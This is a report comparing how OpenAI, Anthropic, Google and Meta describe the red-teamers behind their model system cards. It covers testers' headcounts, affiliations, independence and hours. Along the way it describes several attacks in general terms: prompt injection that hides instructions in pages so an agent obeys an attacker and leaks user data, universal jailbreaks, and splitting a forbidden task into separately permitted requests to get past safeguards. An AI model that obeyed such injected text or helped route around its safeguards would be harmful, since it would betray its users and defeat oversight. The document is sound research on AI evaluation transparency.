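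The GPT-4o list names individual testers without their employers, so readers can't check one security firm's claim that OpenAI credited its work. The firm, ControlPlane, describes on its website how it red-teamed OpenAI's models, including attacks on GPT-4o with hidden spoken instructions and synthetic voices. According to ControlPlane's *OpenAI Red Teaming*, OpenAI's system cards publicly acknowledge all of its contributions. The page is advertising, so it is weak evidence. ControlPlane isn't one of the three organisations in the GPT-4o list. Its staff may be among the 97 individuals, in which case the claim is true in a sense, or its work may have come under another heading.

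OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model later in 2024. It thanks its outside testers on a web page of contributions to o1, without naming any, and repeats the statement about endorsement. The same page names the three employees responsible for external red teaming and four who did internal red teaming. The o1 system card does list individual testers and organisations, so OpenAI had not stopped naming outsiders. Anyone comparing the credits for OpenAI's models therefore has to check more than one document for each model.

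The GPT-4o card showed how much OpenAI could disclose about its testers if it chose to, but that November Ahmad and colleagues left such disclosure optional.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run programs and use a person's connected accounts. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) has a short section on human red teaming, which focused on help with biological weapons and on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" biological capability as a precaution, and covered the biology testing together with the safeguards that this level requires.

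To test for prompt injection, OpenAI used "several organizations focused on cybersecurity testing", which worked in parallel with its own staff to look for ways to steal a user's data. This description gives the testers' general expertise but not the organisations' names, how many people they supplied or how long those people worked.

OpenAI says it keeps the section short, leaving out specific attacks and fixes, to avoid giving future attackers a "roadmap". That is a sensible reason to withhold an attack that still works, but it doesn't seem to apply to the number of testers or the hours they spent. Knowing that three firms had spent 600 hours on the agent, for example, would not help an attacker break it, except perhaps by revealing that the search had been short.

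In tests based on situations that red-teamers had identified, the agent ignored irrelevant instructions in its visual browser 95% of the time. When an attack required it to fetch sensitive information, it resisted only 67% of the time, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI agent. These percentages are for the model alone, without the other protections around it. They also depend on the scenarios tested. The visual browser scenarios came partly from the red-teamers, and a score based on their work would not cover any kind of attack they missed.

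OpenAI was willing to name outside organisations at about the same time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) contains the company's answers to the non-profit's survey, which asked developers which organisations had tested a particular model and for which risks. OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and referred to the system card for its o3 model. Another developer replied that it intended to share its model with certain independent organisations but preferred not to identify them. Most of the organisations OpenAI listed are third-party evaluators, which have an interest in being known. A security firm doing contract work may have no such interest, or may have agreed to keep its work confidential.

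OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its system card is the only one of these documents that gives a total for testers' time. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quotes OpenAI as reporting "more than 9,000 hours of work from over 400 external testers and experts". Testing priorities included violent attack planning, reliable ways round the safeguards, prompt injection and biological weapons.

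The average is easy to work out:

9,000 hours ÷ 400 testers = 22.5 hours each

The average of about 22 hours per person is roughly three working days. Both figures behind it are minimums, so the true average could be somewhat higher or lower, but it is unlikely to be far off. A skilled attacker with a clear target can try a good number of ideas in three days. That is a short time for a specialist who first has to learn how the model behaves and then work through a complicated laboratory procedure.

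The same average can also come from very different exercises. If 200 people spent 5 hours each and another 200 spent 40 hours each, the total would be 9,000 hours, the same as if all 400 had spent 22.5 hours. In the first case, half the testers would account for nearly 90% of the hours. A reader would need the hours for each campaign to tell these possibilities apart.

The single sentence also covers several campaigns with different purposes, so the total of nine thousand hours doesn't tell readers how much testing addressed a particular risk, such as biological weapons. An hour spent on prompt injection doesn't show whether the model would help a bioterrorist. The phrase "testers and experts" also doesn't make clear how many of the 400 were experts, or in what.

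Still, the total is more useful than a headcount alone. Readers can use it to compare GPT-5 with another company's model and, if OpenAI keeps publishing the figure, to see whether later models get more or less attention from testers.

### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

After GPT-5, OpenAI announced plans to rely more on outside red-teaming firms to test its systems as its models became better at hacking, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. It also planned to restrict some abilities to trusted partners. Hiring firms makes sense for cybersecurity, where specialist companies already do this work for banks and software makers, but it also means that information about the testers has to pass through another organisation before it reaches readers.

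The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, mentions "targeted red-teaming" for advanced cybersecurity and biology. The same sentence gives a number only for a different group, the nearly 200 early-access partners who gave feedback on real uses of the model. Readers could easily mistake these partners for red-teamers, but they don't belong in that count. They may find faults in their daily work, but most of them are not trying to make the model do harm.

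The card also shows how human testers' attacks shape later tests. Before it released GPT-5.4, OpenAI had replaced an older set of standard attacks with a harder one derived from red-teaming exercises. In the new test, an attacker can probe the model over several messages, see how it responds and change tactics. A chart of automatic results can therefore depend on ideas that human testers had months before. If those testers overlooked a kind of attack, the test could omit it too, and the reader would have no obvious reason to suspect that people were involved.

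OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI says it tested their safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release. "Expert humans and external testers" looked for gaps in the safeguards. OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get round a model's safeguards for many different requests.

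One such chip would need about 80 years to do that much computing. But the wording about people is too loose to show whether the "expert humans" were employees, outsiders or both. The difference in detail may simply reflect what is easy to measure, since computers log their running time, while a firm of testers may charge a fixed fee rather than by the hour. Still, the lack of detail about people makes OpenAI's claim about intensity hard to check. The automated testing may well have been larger than ever, but the card gives no total for human testing to compare with the 9,000 hours for GPT-5.

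The computing time also doesn't show how much testing people did, and one can't stand in for the other. An automated attacker can try millions of variations on a known trick, but a person with experience of real attacks may notice a weakness that nobody had thought to search for.

Later in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says that "four private red teaming organizations" tested the safeguards. It doesn't name them or say how many people they used or how many hours those people spent. The card does name other outside bodies, including Apollo Research and UK AISI, a government institute. A reader can therefore look up the institute's record and ask it questions, which isn't possible for the four unnamed firms.

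The figure of four counts organisations, not people. Four firms are probably better than one, because they are likely to have different habits and favourite techniques. But outsiders cannot check whether the four are rivals with separate methods or draw on the same pool of freelancers, which is possible in a small field.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described it as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The summary in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes part of the company's confidence in the model to a "program of rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation".

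The Astra card describes the private testers in nearly the same words as the GPT-5.6 card, as four organisations, with no names, headcount or person-hours. UK AISI and Apollo Research again appear by name. Readers can't tell whether the four organisations are the same ones as in July. Returning firms would have had two months' experience of OpenAI's safeguards, but new firms might have had more new ideas.

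The card does name one private company in connection with attacks. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, which builds automated red-teaming tools and evaluations, to test Astra's resistance to prompt injection. Gray Swan gains publicity from being named alongside its own test. This suggests that OpenAI has no blanket policy against naming private firms, though a contract with one of the four organisations could still require confidentiality from either side.

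Automated attackers also play a bigger part in the tests of Astra. OpenAI used models such as GPT-Red, which it trained to invent attacks, to write fixed sets of difficult prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half the prompts in each set came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that the model hadn't just learned to resist the attackers it trained against. A separate test used attackers that adjust their strategy over several messages, which OpenAI derived from internal red-teaming exercises. OpenAI specifies what each automated attacker did but gives no comparable detail about the people whose exercises supplied the strategies.

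*Path to Astra*, OpenAI's separate article about the model's safeguards, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also mentions continued "internal and external red-teaming". The refusal rate applies to the attacks tested, and how far it carries over to new ones depends on how skilled the attackers were.

### The cards against the six fields

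The table uses the same three marks as the invented biology sentence. Each row covers one passage, because a card can describe some testers well and others badly.

| Passage | Number | Expertise | Affiliation | Independence | Recruitment | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, report and system card, March 2023 | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Absent | Stated | Absent |
| GPT-4V, separate credits, 2023 | Partly stated | Absent | Partly stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
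| GPT-4o, red-teaming phases and credits, August 2024 | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Absent | Partly stated |
| ChatGPT agent, prompt-injection testers, July 2025 | Absent | Partly stated | Partly stated | Absent | Partly stated | Absent |
| GPT-5, sentence quoted by CyberScoop, August 2025 | Stated | Absent | Partly stated | Absent | Absent | Stated |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, four private organisations, 2026 | Absent | Partly stated | Partly stated | Absent | Partly stated | Absent |

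Some of these marks are debatable. "More than 50" and "over 400" are minimums, but they count as stated because a reader can enter them without guessing. The mention of four private organisations gets no mark for number, because it puts no useful limit on the number of people. It gets a partial mark for recruitment, because it shows that OpenAI went through organisations instead of approaching individuals. It also gets a partial mark for affiliation because of the word "private", as the sentence about GPT-5 does for "external".

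The marks are also crude because every row gets "partly stated" for affiliation, even though a list of 97 names is much more useful than the phrase "several organizations". A reader could work out where most of the GPT-4o testers worked in a few days, but could not identify the prompt-injection testers from the agent card.

OpenAI's disclosure is weakest on the testers' independence. Only the GPT-4o passage earns even a partial mark, for describing the tasks and the testers' access, and none of the passages shows whether the testers could have published a finding that OpenAI disliked. The early documents come closest in the statement about endorsement, but it covers only whether readers should assume that the testers approved of the release (they should not), and not whether the testers were free to disapprove in public.

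OpenAI sometimes revises system cards after release. On 3 August 2026, nearly four weeks after publishing the GPT-5.6 card, it added a passage about GPT-Red and how it attacks models. The Astra card's change log has six entries for September alone, including corrections to health scores and a new appendix on two smaller models. None mentions human testers, but OpenAI could add the number of testers and their total hours in the same way.

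## What do Anthropic's Claude system cards say about testers?

Anthropic's 2026 system cards name many of the outside organisations that tested its Claude models but seldom give the number of testers. A good example is the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain requests about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers Mythos, which has looser safeguards, only to people and organisations it has vetted.

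The card is more than 200 pages long, and information about testers is scattered through it. In a short section on external testing, Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations in-house, thanks the outside testers as a group, and refers readers to later chapters for what each contributed. A separate document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, describes how the company seeks advice from outside experts.

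Anthropic also hires crowdworkers through "data work platforms" for jobs that include adversarial testing. It says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces, but the paragraph about these workers doesn't include the platforms' names, the number of workers or their pay.

### Biological and chemical risks

For the tests on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic used experts in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity. They worked with the model on scenarios for a catastrophic attack, then scored how much it had helped them. A score of 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. They also scored how feasible each scenario was. Most of the experts used an earlier version of the model without its usual safeguards, so that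 refusals wouldn't hide what it could do.

Two of the three chemists found the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it a 0. With so few chemists, replacing one could have changed the result. Anthropic doesn't give their individual backgrounds, so readers can't tell whether the chemist who gave the 0 was the most experienced of the three or the least used to working with AI.

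The biologists gave the model a median score of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic doesn't say how many biologists there were. A chart has a dot for each rating, but one expert could have rated several scenarios, so the number of dots might not match the number of people. Some of the biologists had also tested the previous model, Mythos 5, and they rated the new one as equal or worse.

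Anthropic also does not make clear how many of the experts worked for the company. It describes "internal and external panels" of experts and non-experts in one passage, and "internal expert and non-expert red teaming" with defence specialists in another. The second phrase could mean that the specialists were employees, or only that Anthropic ran the exercise itself.

These details matter because Anthropic relied on the testers when deciding whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2, its threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It decided that the model fell short, partly because testers found that it had few original ideas and showed poor judgement. Anthropic says its automated biology tests are necessary but not sufficient for this decision, so readers have to rely partly on the opinion of a panel whose size they don't know.

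Anthropic gives much more detail about an exercise with a harmless goal. Working with Frontier Design Group, it paired five PhD-level biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The exercise tested whether generalists using the model could match specialists. If they could, the model might also help generalists do something dangerous.

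Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three included general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Because Anthropic gives the make-up of the teams, readers can see that there were only two specialist teams, so one unusually good or bad team could easily have changed the comparison.

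Even here, the headcount is slightly uncertain. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but five biologists with one partner each would make ten people. One person may not have answered, or two biologists may have shared a partner. If nine people each worked for the full 16 hours, the total effort was:

9 people × 16 hours = 144 person-hours

For the first time, Anthropic also asked its own STEM Fellows to help with the red teaming. The fellows followed instructions similar to the experts', but significant gaps made their plans only marginally feasible. They reported that they needed their own knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers, which suggests that a less knowledgeable group would have got less out of the model. Anthropic doesn't say how many fellows took part or what they had studied.

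The largest headcount in the biology chapter is for a comparison group, whose members did not test Claude. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has given 57 people a genetic sequence design task since 2018, and Anthropic compared Claude's scores with theirs. Anthropic says these people came from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology and were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. Because they served as a comparison group, Anthropic disclosed more about them than about the biologists who tried to get dangerous help from the model.

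Several other organisations, including SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), appear in the chapter because they helped to write automated tests. Writing a test is different from attacking a model, so counting every organisation in the chapter would overestimate the number of outside testers. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and corrected the credits two days later by adding a note about CAIS's contribution to a virology test.

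By November, Anthropic was reporting larger exercises. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next models' system card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results for two scenarios with 16 participants each, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. If every participant used the full 16 hours, the two scenarios took 512 person-hours, about three and a half times as many as the crop exercise. Between 16 and 32 different people took part, depending on how many did both scenarios.

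In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in the time allowed without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the other scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. Neither group tried the work without the model, so the value of their judgments depends on how well they knew the field. The quoted passages mention a team of bacteriophage experts but don't give anyone's qualifications.

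Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the new model falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but doubts that this kind of exercise would give warning before someone learns to work around the models' weaknesses. This is partly a worry about the testers, because if none of them is unusually good at getting results from a model, the exercise will underestimate what the model can do for someone who is.

### Cyber capabilities

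The tests of Mythos 5.1's hacking ability involved almost no human testers. In each of the four tests Anthropic reports, the model attempted many technical problems and software checked the results. Anthropic developed one of the tests with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In that test, the model had to exploit flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, and it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts.

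Most of the tester fields don't apply here, so their absence isn't a failure of disclosure. As before, the organisations named wrote the tests. A group led from the University of California, Berkeley, built another of the four tests with collaborators at several universities and companies, including Anthropic. The closest thing to a human role in that test was checking an automatic judge against expert-audited examples.

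The four tests didn't include people working with the model, which limits what the results show. A skilled hacker might have helped the model get further by noticing when it was stuck or suggesting a different approach.

### Safeguards

People played a larger part in testing Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking requests. Anthropic hired outside organisations for this, and the card names them. Trajectory Labs spent "roughly 74 hours" on the model and sent it more than 6,500 requests. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts, some automated and some written by hand.

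The 74 hours is one of the few totals the card gives for testers' time. Over that time, requests averaged about 88 an hour, or one every 41 seconds. That is too fast for one person to write each request and read the answer, so the testers probably used software to send many of them. Anthropic doesn't say whether 74 hours is the combined time of everyone involved or the length of the exercise. For 10a Labs, Anthropic gives no hours and doesn't indicate how many of the prompts came from people.

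Anthropic is more open about what the testers found. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that one involved work its policy allows, and that in the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that were each permitted. Six of those ten produced no working attack. The other four succeeded only with help from a second, weaker model, and Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable.

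The passage includes both the testers' count and Anthropic's reasons for discounting it. Anthropic may well be right, but the explanation is in its own words. Trajectory Labs was working under contract, and the passage doesn't show whether the firm agreed.

Gray Swan, the security company that also worked on GPT-6 Astra, tested the same safeguards with an automated attacker. It had trained the attacker partly on techniques from its public competitions, in which people try to break AI models. The attacker got useful information for only two of 200 harmful or borderline questions.

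The competitions also supplied attacks for a separate test of prompt injection, which Gray Swan built with UK AISI, its American counterpart and several AI developers. The 1,804 attacks selected had worked well across different models. Anthropic notes that models usually do worse on the test if they were targets in the competitions, because competitors tailor their attacks to the model they are attacking. A good score is therefore less impressive for a model that wasn't a target.

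### Child safety and elections

For its child safety and elections tests, Anthropic relied on "internal policy experts" and Claude Opus 4.6. The experts described imaginary users, including what each wanted and how they would try to get it. Claude Opus 4.6 then played these users in conversations with the new model, and the experts read transcripts to see how the new model had behaved. Anthropic names no outside organisation in its accounts of these tests.

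The experts were Anthropic employees, but little else about them is clear. "Policy expert" could mean a former child-protection worker, an election lawyer or someone who has mainly written rules for websites. Anthropic doesn't say how many experts there were or how many transcripts they read.

The testers' background matters most where they had to decide whether a bad answer was dangerous. In some long conversations, the model accepted users' claims that they wanted to protect children and gave specific details of how abusers gain a child's trust. Anthropic concluded that this would not meaningfully help an abuser, because child-protection material contains the same level of detail. This may be correct, but it depends on how abusers behave and what they already know, so readers would have more reason to accept it from someone who had worked on such cases.

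The election tests used longer conversations, along with 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests that Anthropic modelled on patterns in real use. Real use provides good examples, but only of what people have already tried. Someone who has run elections in several countries might think of a deception that hasn't appeared in Anthropic's data, and readers can't tell whether anyone with that kind of experience was involved.

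### METR's assessments

Of the outside evaluators in these cards, METR's work is the easiest to follow because Anthropic prints METR's findings in METR's own words. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days to assess whether it could speed up AI research. The length of access doesn't show how many people worked on the assessment or for how many hours.

Anthropic describes METR's assessment as external testing. METR reached its own judgement, but says it relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It supplemented these sources with only three tests of its own.

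METR also used another source of evidence that it was "not able to disclose at this time", and it gives no reason. No other outside tester openly withholds anything about its work in the card's account, and METR does so only here. Anthropic says it left some measures of its research speed out of the public version of a separate risk report because they are sensitive. It doesn't say it redacted any details about testers, so it gives no reason for leaving out the number of biologists or policy experts.

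METR published its own copy of its findings on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, with a note on independence. METR (2026) says it worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could then review and edit. METR approved the final text in the card. It again had 10 business days and this time used five tasks.

According to the note, METR had no fee at stake, but Anthropic controlled access to the model and could suggest changes to the findings, both of which could limit METR's independence. METR also says it wasn't checking whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds, which matters when Anthropic cites the results in support of its decisions.

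A system card's summary can mislead readers about how much the card discloses about testers. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that "external testing produced findings consistent with this determination" without naming the testers, although METR's findings are in the same document. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names both METR and Frontier Design.

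METR also seems to have some freedom to publish findings that are awkward for Anthropic. A few days before Mowshowitz reviewed the Fable 5.2 card, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz used the estimate to argue that Anthropic should have treated Fable 5.2 as reaching the company's threshold for automated research.

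### The cards against the six fields

Every row of the table except the last covers the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The last row covers only the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, and the full card may contain more.

| Passage | Number | Expertise | Affiliation | Independence | Recruitment | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry experts | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
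| Crop-protection exercise with Frontier Design Group | Stated | Stated | Partly stated | Absent | Partly stated | Partly stated |
| Safeguards, Trajectory Labs | Absent | Partly stated | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Stated |
| Safeguards, 10a Labs | Absent | Partly stated | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |
| Child safety and elections, policy experts | Absent | Partly stated | Stated | Partly stated | Absent | Absent |
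| AI research, METR | Absent | Partly stated | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |
| Fable 5.2, two scenarios quoted by Mowshowitz | Stated | Partly stated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly stated |

The crop exercise gets full marks for expertise because the system card gives the biologists' level of education and fields, although "LLM expert" is vague. It gets only partial marks for effort because participants had up to 16 hours, and some may have finished early. We assume that Trajectory Labs' 74 hours were time actually worked, although this is uncertain.

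In the table, Anthropic gives headcounts for organised trials, where the number of participants is part of the result, but it names red-teaming firms without giving headcounts. None of the passages gives both a full headcount and the testers' employers. The cards all date from within about five months of each other, so the table can't show whether Anthropic now discloses more or less about testers than it did at the time of Claude 2.

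### The Constitutional Classifiers paper

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports on a much larger group of testers. It describes a safeguard made of separate AI models that read a user's requests and Claude's answers and block harmful content. The researchers trained these models on examples generated from written rules, or a "constitution". They wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak that would get Claude to answer forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

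Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to take part through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay people to find security flaws. The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions a tester got answered.

The testers weren't fully independent, because Anthropic chose the questions and set the terms. But readers can tell that this payment scheme encouraged them to find faults, since they earned more for results that made Anthropic look bad.

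Sharma and colleagues also measured the testers' effort unusually carefully. They estimated the time spent from usage logs, which they checked against participants' reports. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000" hours in the paper's summary is a cautious figure based on the bottom of that range.

The 405 people were invited, and an invitation doesn't show that someone took part, so 405 is an upper limit on the number of testers. This affects the average:

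4,720 hours ÷ 405 people ≈ 11.7 hours each

4,720 hours ÷ 203 people ≈ 23.3 hours each

The first figure would be right if everyone had accepted, and the second if about half had. Either way, the search was far bigger than Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of work on Fable 5.1. Anthropic also mentions a continuing bug bounty among the protections for its 2026 models, so the firms it hired before release weren't the only ones looking for flaws.

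Nobody found a universal jailbreak. No report showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, and under a stricter standard, no tester got more than six answers. One report had looked like a success, but it resulted from a programming error that let some text through after the safeguard had flagged it, not from a fault in the part that most interested the researchers.

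The 3,000 hours of human attacks apply only to an early prototype, which refused far more requests than later versions. The researchers then built an improved safeguard that added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals in ordinary use, but they report automated tests of that version, not a similar amount of human testing. The paper's summary gives the two results close together, so a reader could conclude that people had spent those hours attacking the improved version.

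The paper is more informative than the September card about testers' effort and pay. It gives an estimate of their time with a margin of error, a maximum reward and a rule for earning it, while the card gives no rates of pay and only one rough total of 74 hours from a safeguards firm. This makes sense, because the paper's main claim is that many people tried hard and failed.

The card discloses more than the paper on other points. It identifies the biologists in the crop exercise by degree and field, while the paper's introduction describes the 405 only as "including experienced red teamers". The card also names the firms that tested Fable's safeguards, while Sharma and colleagues, in a footnote about an earlier stage of their work, mention testing by "external organizations and individuals" without naming any.

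Anthropic's research papers do not always describe testers more fully than its cards. Its 2022 study of crowdworkers also describes its testers at some length, but papers like these are about red teaming, so there is an obvious reason to describe the people who did it. The cards, too, describe people most fully when they took part in organised trials, where Anthropic needed the numbers to explain its results.

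## What do Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama documents say about testers?

Google published exact figures for the employees who tested its first Gemini chatbot, but in a later model card it described its outside testers only as "third party external testers". For Llama 2, Meta gave one large headcount that combined employees and outsiders. In 2026, Meta named several companies that had tested its new Muse models, but it gave hours for only some of the work and no headcount for the people who attacked the model.

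Anyone who wants to know who tested a particular Gemini model might have to search three documents. A Gemini model usually has a short model card. It may also have a longer technical report, a separate report under the Frontier Safety Framework (Google's rules for handling severe risks from its models), or both. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* web page lists 28 cards for Gemini models, 16 of them dated 2026.

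### Gemini 1.0 and Google's own staff

Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes the red teaming of Gemini Advanced, a chatbot built on the first-generation Ultra model. The testers were 164 Google employees from 65 offices in 24 countries, who submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations. Google says it trained them for the work and describes them as full-time staff with expertise in "multiple domains", which it doesn't list.

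The average per tester is low:

1,400 queries ÷ 164 testers ≈ 8.5 each

Eight or nine conversations per tester should be enough to catch common problems, but the testers could easily miss rare ones. If the chatbot failed in one conversation in 1,000, a team that tried 1,400 would have about a 25% chance of never seeing the failure (0.999^1,400 ≈ 0.25). Testers who knew where to look would be more likely to find it.

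Having testers in different countries is useful for a product with users all over the world, because an employee in Brazil may recognise a local slur that a colleague in California would miss. But all 164 worked for Google and had been through its training, so they may have shared its idea of what a bad answer looks like.

Google also ran a "dogfooding" programme, in which employees use a product before customers do. In the first 14 hours, tens of thousands of them sent about 100,000 queries, an average of at most ten each. Google collected just over 190 survey responses and held 11 interviews. Many of these people were experts in some field, and Google asked them to test its policies as well as the product's functions. But the report doesn't show how many were trying to make the chatbot misbehave, so they shouldn't be counted as red-teamers, and neither should the early-access partners for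 GPT-5.5.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its "third party external testers"

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the card was still missing, although Google had promised governments that it would be open about its models' risks. A spokesperson told the magazine that Google had tested the model before release through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", but the quoted statement does not mention outside testers.

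Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. According to PauseAI, a campaign group that was preparing an open letter to put pressure on Google over the release, the first version did not mention external testing, and Google added the phrase "third party external testers" on 28 April. The wording of the cards fits this account. In the April card, Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities, "coming soon". By 9 May, Google had removed that promise and put the results in the card itself, in the same chapter as the phrase about outside testers.

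In the May version, Google writes that it tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks both internally and through outside testers, but adds, "Here, we report solely on internal evaluations". The card doesn't name the outside organisations or give the number of testers, their methods or their findings. It covers two versions of the model, from March and May, and doesn't show which one the outside testers had.

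This omission matters most for chemistry. Google's internal experts asked the model open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear topics and judged its answers. Google didn't do this for chemistry, where its own published results come from multiple-choice questions, but it notes that its outside testers "include chemistry in their assessments". Any open-ended chemistry questions would therefore have come from the outside testers, whose findings are not in the card.

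Google discloses a little more about its internal testers. "Assurance evaluations" are done by evaluators who "sit outside of the model development team" and "independently assess" decisions about safety. They keep their test questions from the developers so that nobody can train the model to pass, and they report back only general findings. The card presents these evaluators as part of Google's own process, so "independently" means independent of the development team, not of the company. An internal council then reviewed the results and decided whether to release the model.

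The card also lists human red teaming by "specialist teams", but doesn't give their size or specialities, or say whether their attacks succeeded. Its table of safety results doesn't include their findings. Google says those results come from automated evaluations and "not human evaluation or red teaming".

In the passage on open-ended questions, Google uses "a PhD plus many years of experience" to describe the people who could answer the hardest questions. For the people who marked the model's answers, it uses only the term "domain experts".

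Fortune quoted an AI governance expert, Bankston, who complained that the first card lacked details of red teaming. Bankston thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have decided to hold back the results until the model left preview. If the tests were unfinished, Google would have had no results to disclose.

### Checking the half page

In a July 2025 inventory, the Future of Life Institute counted how many pages seven developers gave to safety testing. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it recorded half a page on external evaluations, on page 10 of a 17-page card. The May version of the card matches that description, with 17 pages and the outside testers on page 10.

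The inventory's figure of half a page overstates the coverage of outside testers. Two sentences on that page mention them, 22 words in all, and the sentence in between rules out any results. Nearly everything else on the page concerns Google's internal tests. Some of those used "external benchmarks", sets of questions written by other organisations, and the Institute may have counted these as external evaluations even though Google ran them itself. The figure may also result from rounding, since every page count in the inventory is a multiple of one half, which makes half a page the smallest entry possible for any mention.

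The Institute's figure is therefore correct in that the card mentions outside testing, but the card does not contain half a page of information about testers.

### What Google published after the card

Google promised to follow the card with a fuller technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. That report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), has a section on external safety testing. The guide to its safety chapter introduces the section as what "independent testers discovered about our system's safety". People who used the preview in the spring did not have this section when deciding whether to trust the model.

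Google published the Gemini 3 Pro model card and safety results together with the model in November 2025. Mowshowitz considered this an improvement but was disappointed by how little Google had disclosed about external testing, and could not understand why it did not name the institutions. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) opens by stating that it contains more essential information than earlier cards, and gives the training data, distribution and intended uses as examples.

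The names of the testing institutions would be particularly helpful for this model because the risks are so varied. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and includes an exploratory look at misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. An institution that excels at testing for one of these risks may have no experience of another. If readers knew which institutions took part, they could at least check whether each area had a suitable tester.

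Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate" to "help inform and guide the approach". An outside adviser who never used the model could satisfy this wording.

Google describes the testers of its consumer product, the Gemini app, in similar terms. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents on an MIT website, quotes Google as saying that "trust and safety teams and external raters" red-team the app, and notes that Google doesn't name them. "Raters" is also vague, since raters usually score a model's answers, which takes different skills from attacking the model.

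### Llama 2 and its 350 people

Meta released Llama 2 as a model that anyone could download. The accompanying paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes red teaming by "internal employees, contract workers, and external vendors". These groups included "over 350 people", among them experts in eleven fields, including machine learning, cybersecurity, law, civil rights, election fraud and creative writing.

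Meta gives a total of 350 people but doesn't say how many were employees and how many came from vendors. It says the teams included experts but doesn't give their number, so its description would fit 40 experts as well as 350.

At least one later work has misread the sentence. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes the team as "a diverse group of 350 experts from various professional backgrounds", but Meta had written "including domain experts". This small change turns a mixed workforce into a panel of 350 specialists, so anyone who relied on the survey would overestimate the testers' skill. Separate numbers for experts and non-experts would have prevented the error.

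Meta specifically tested whether its models could help people produce weapons, but the eleven fields it lists don't include biology, chemistry or nuclear physics. It may have used experts it left off the list, or relied on people from other fields. Readers would especially want to know which it did for these tests.

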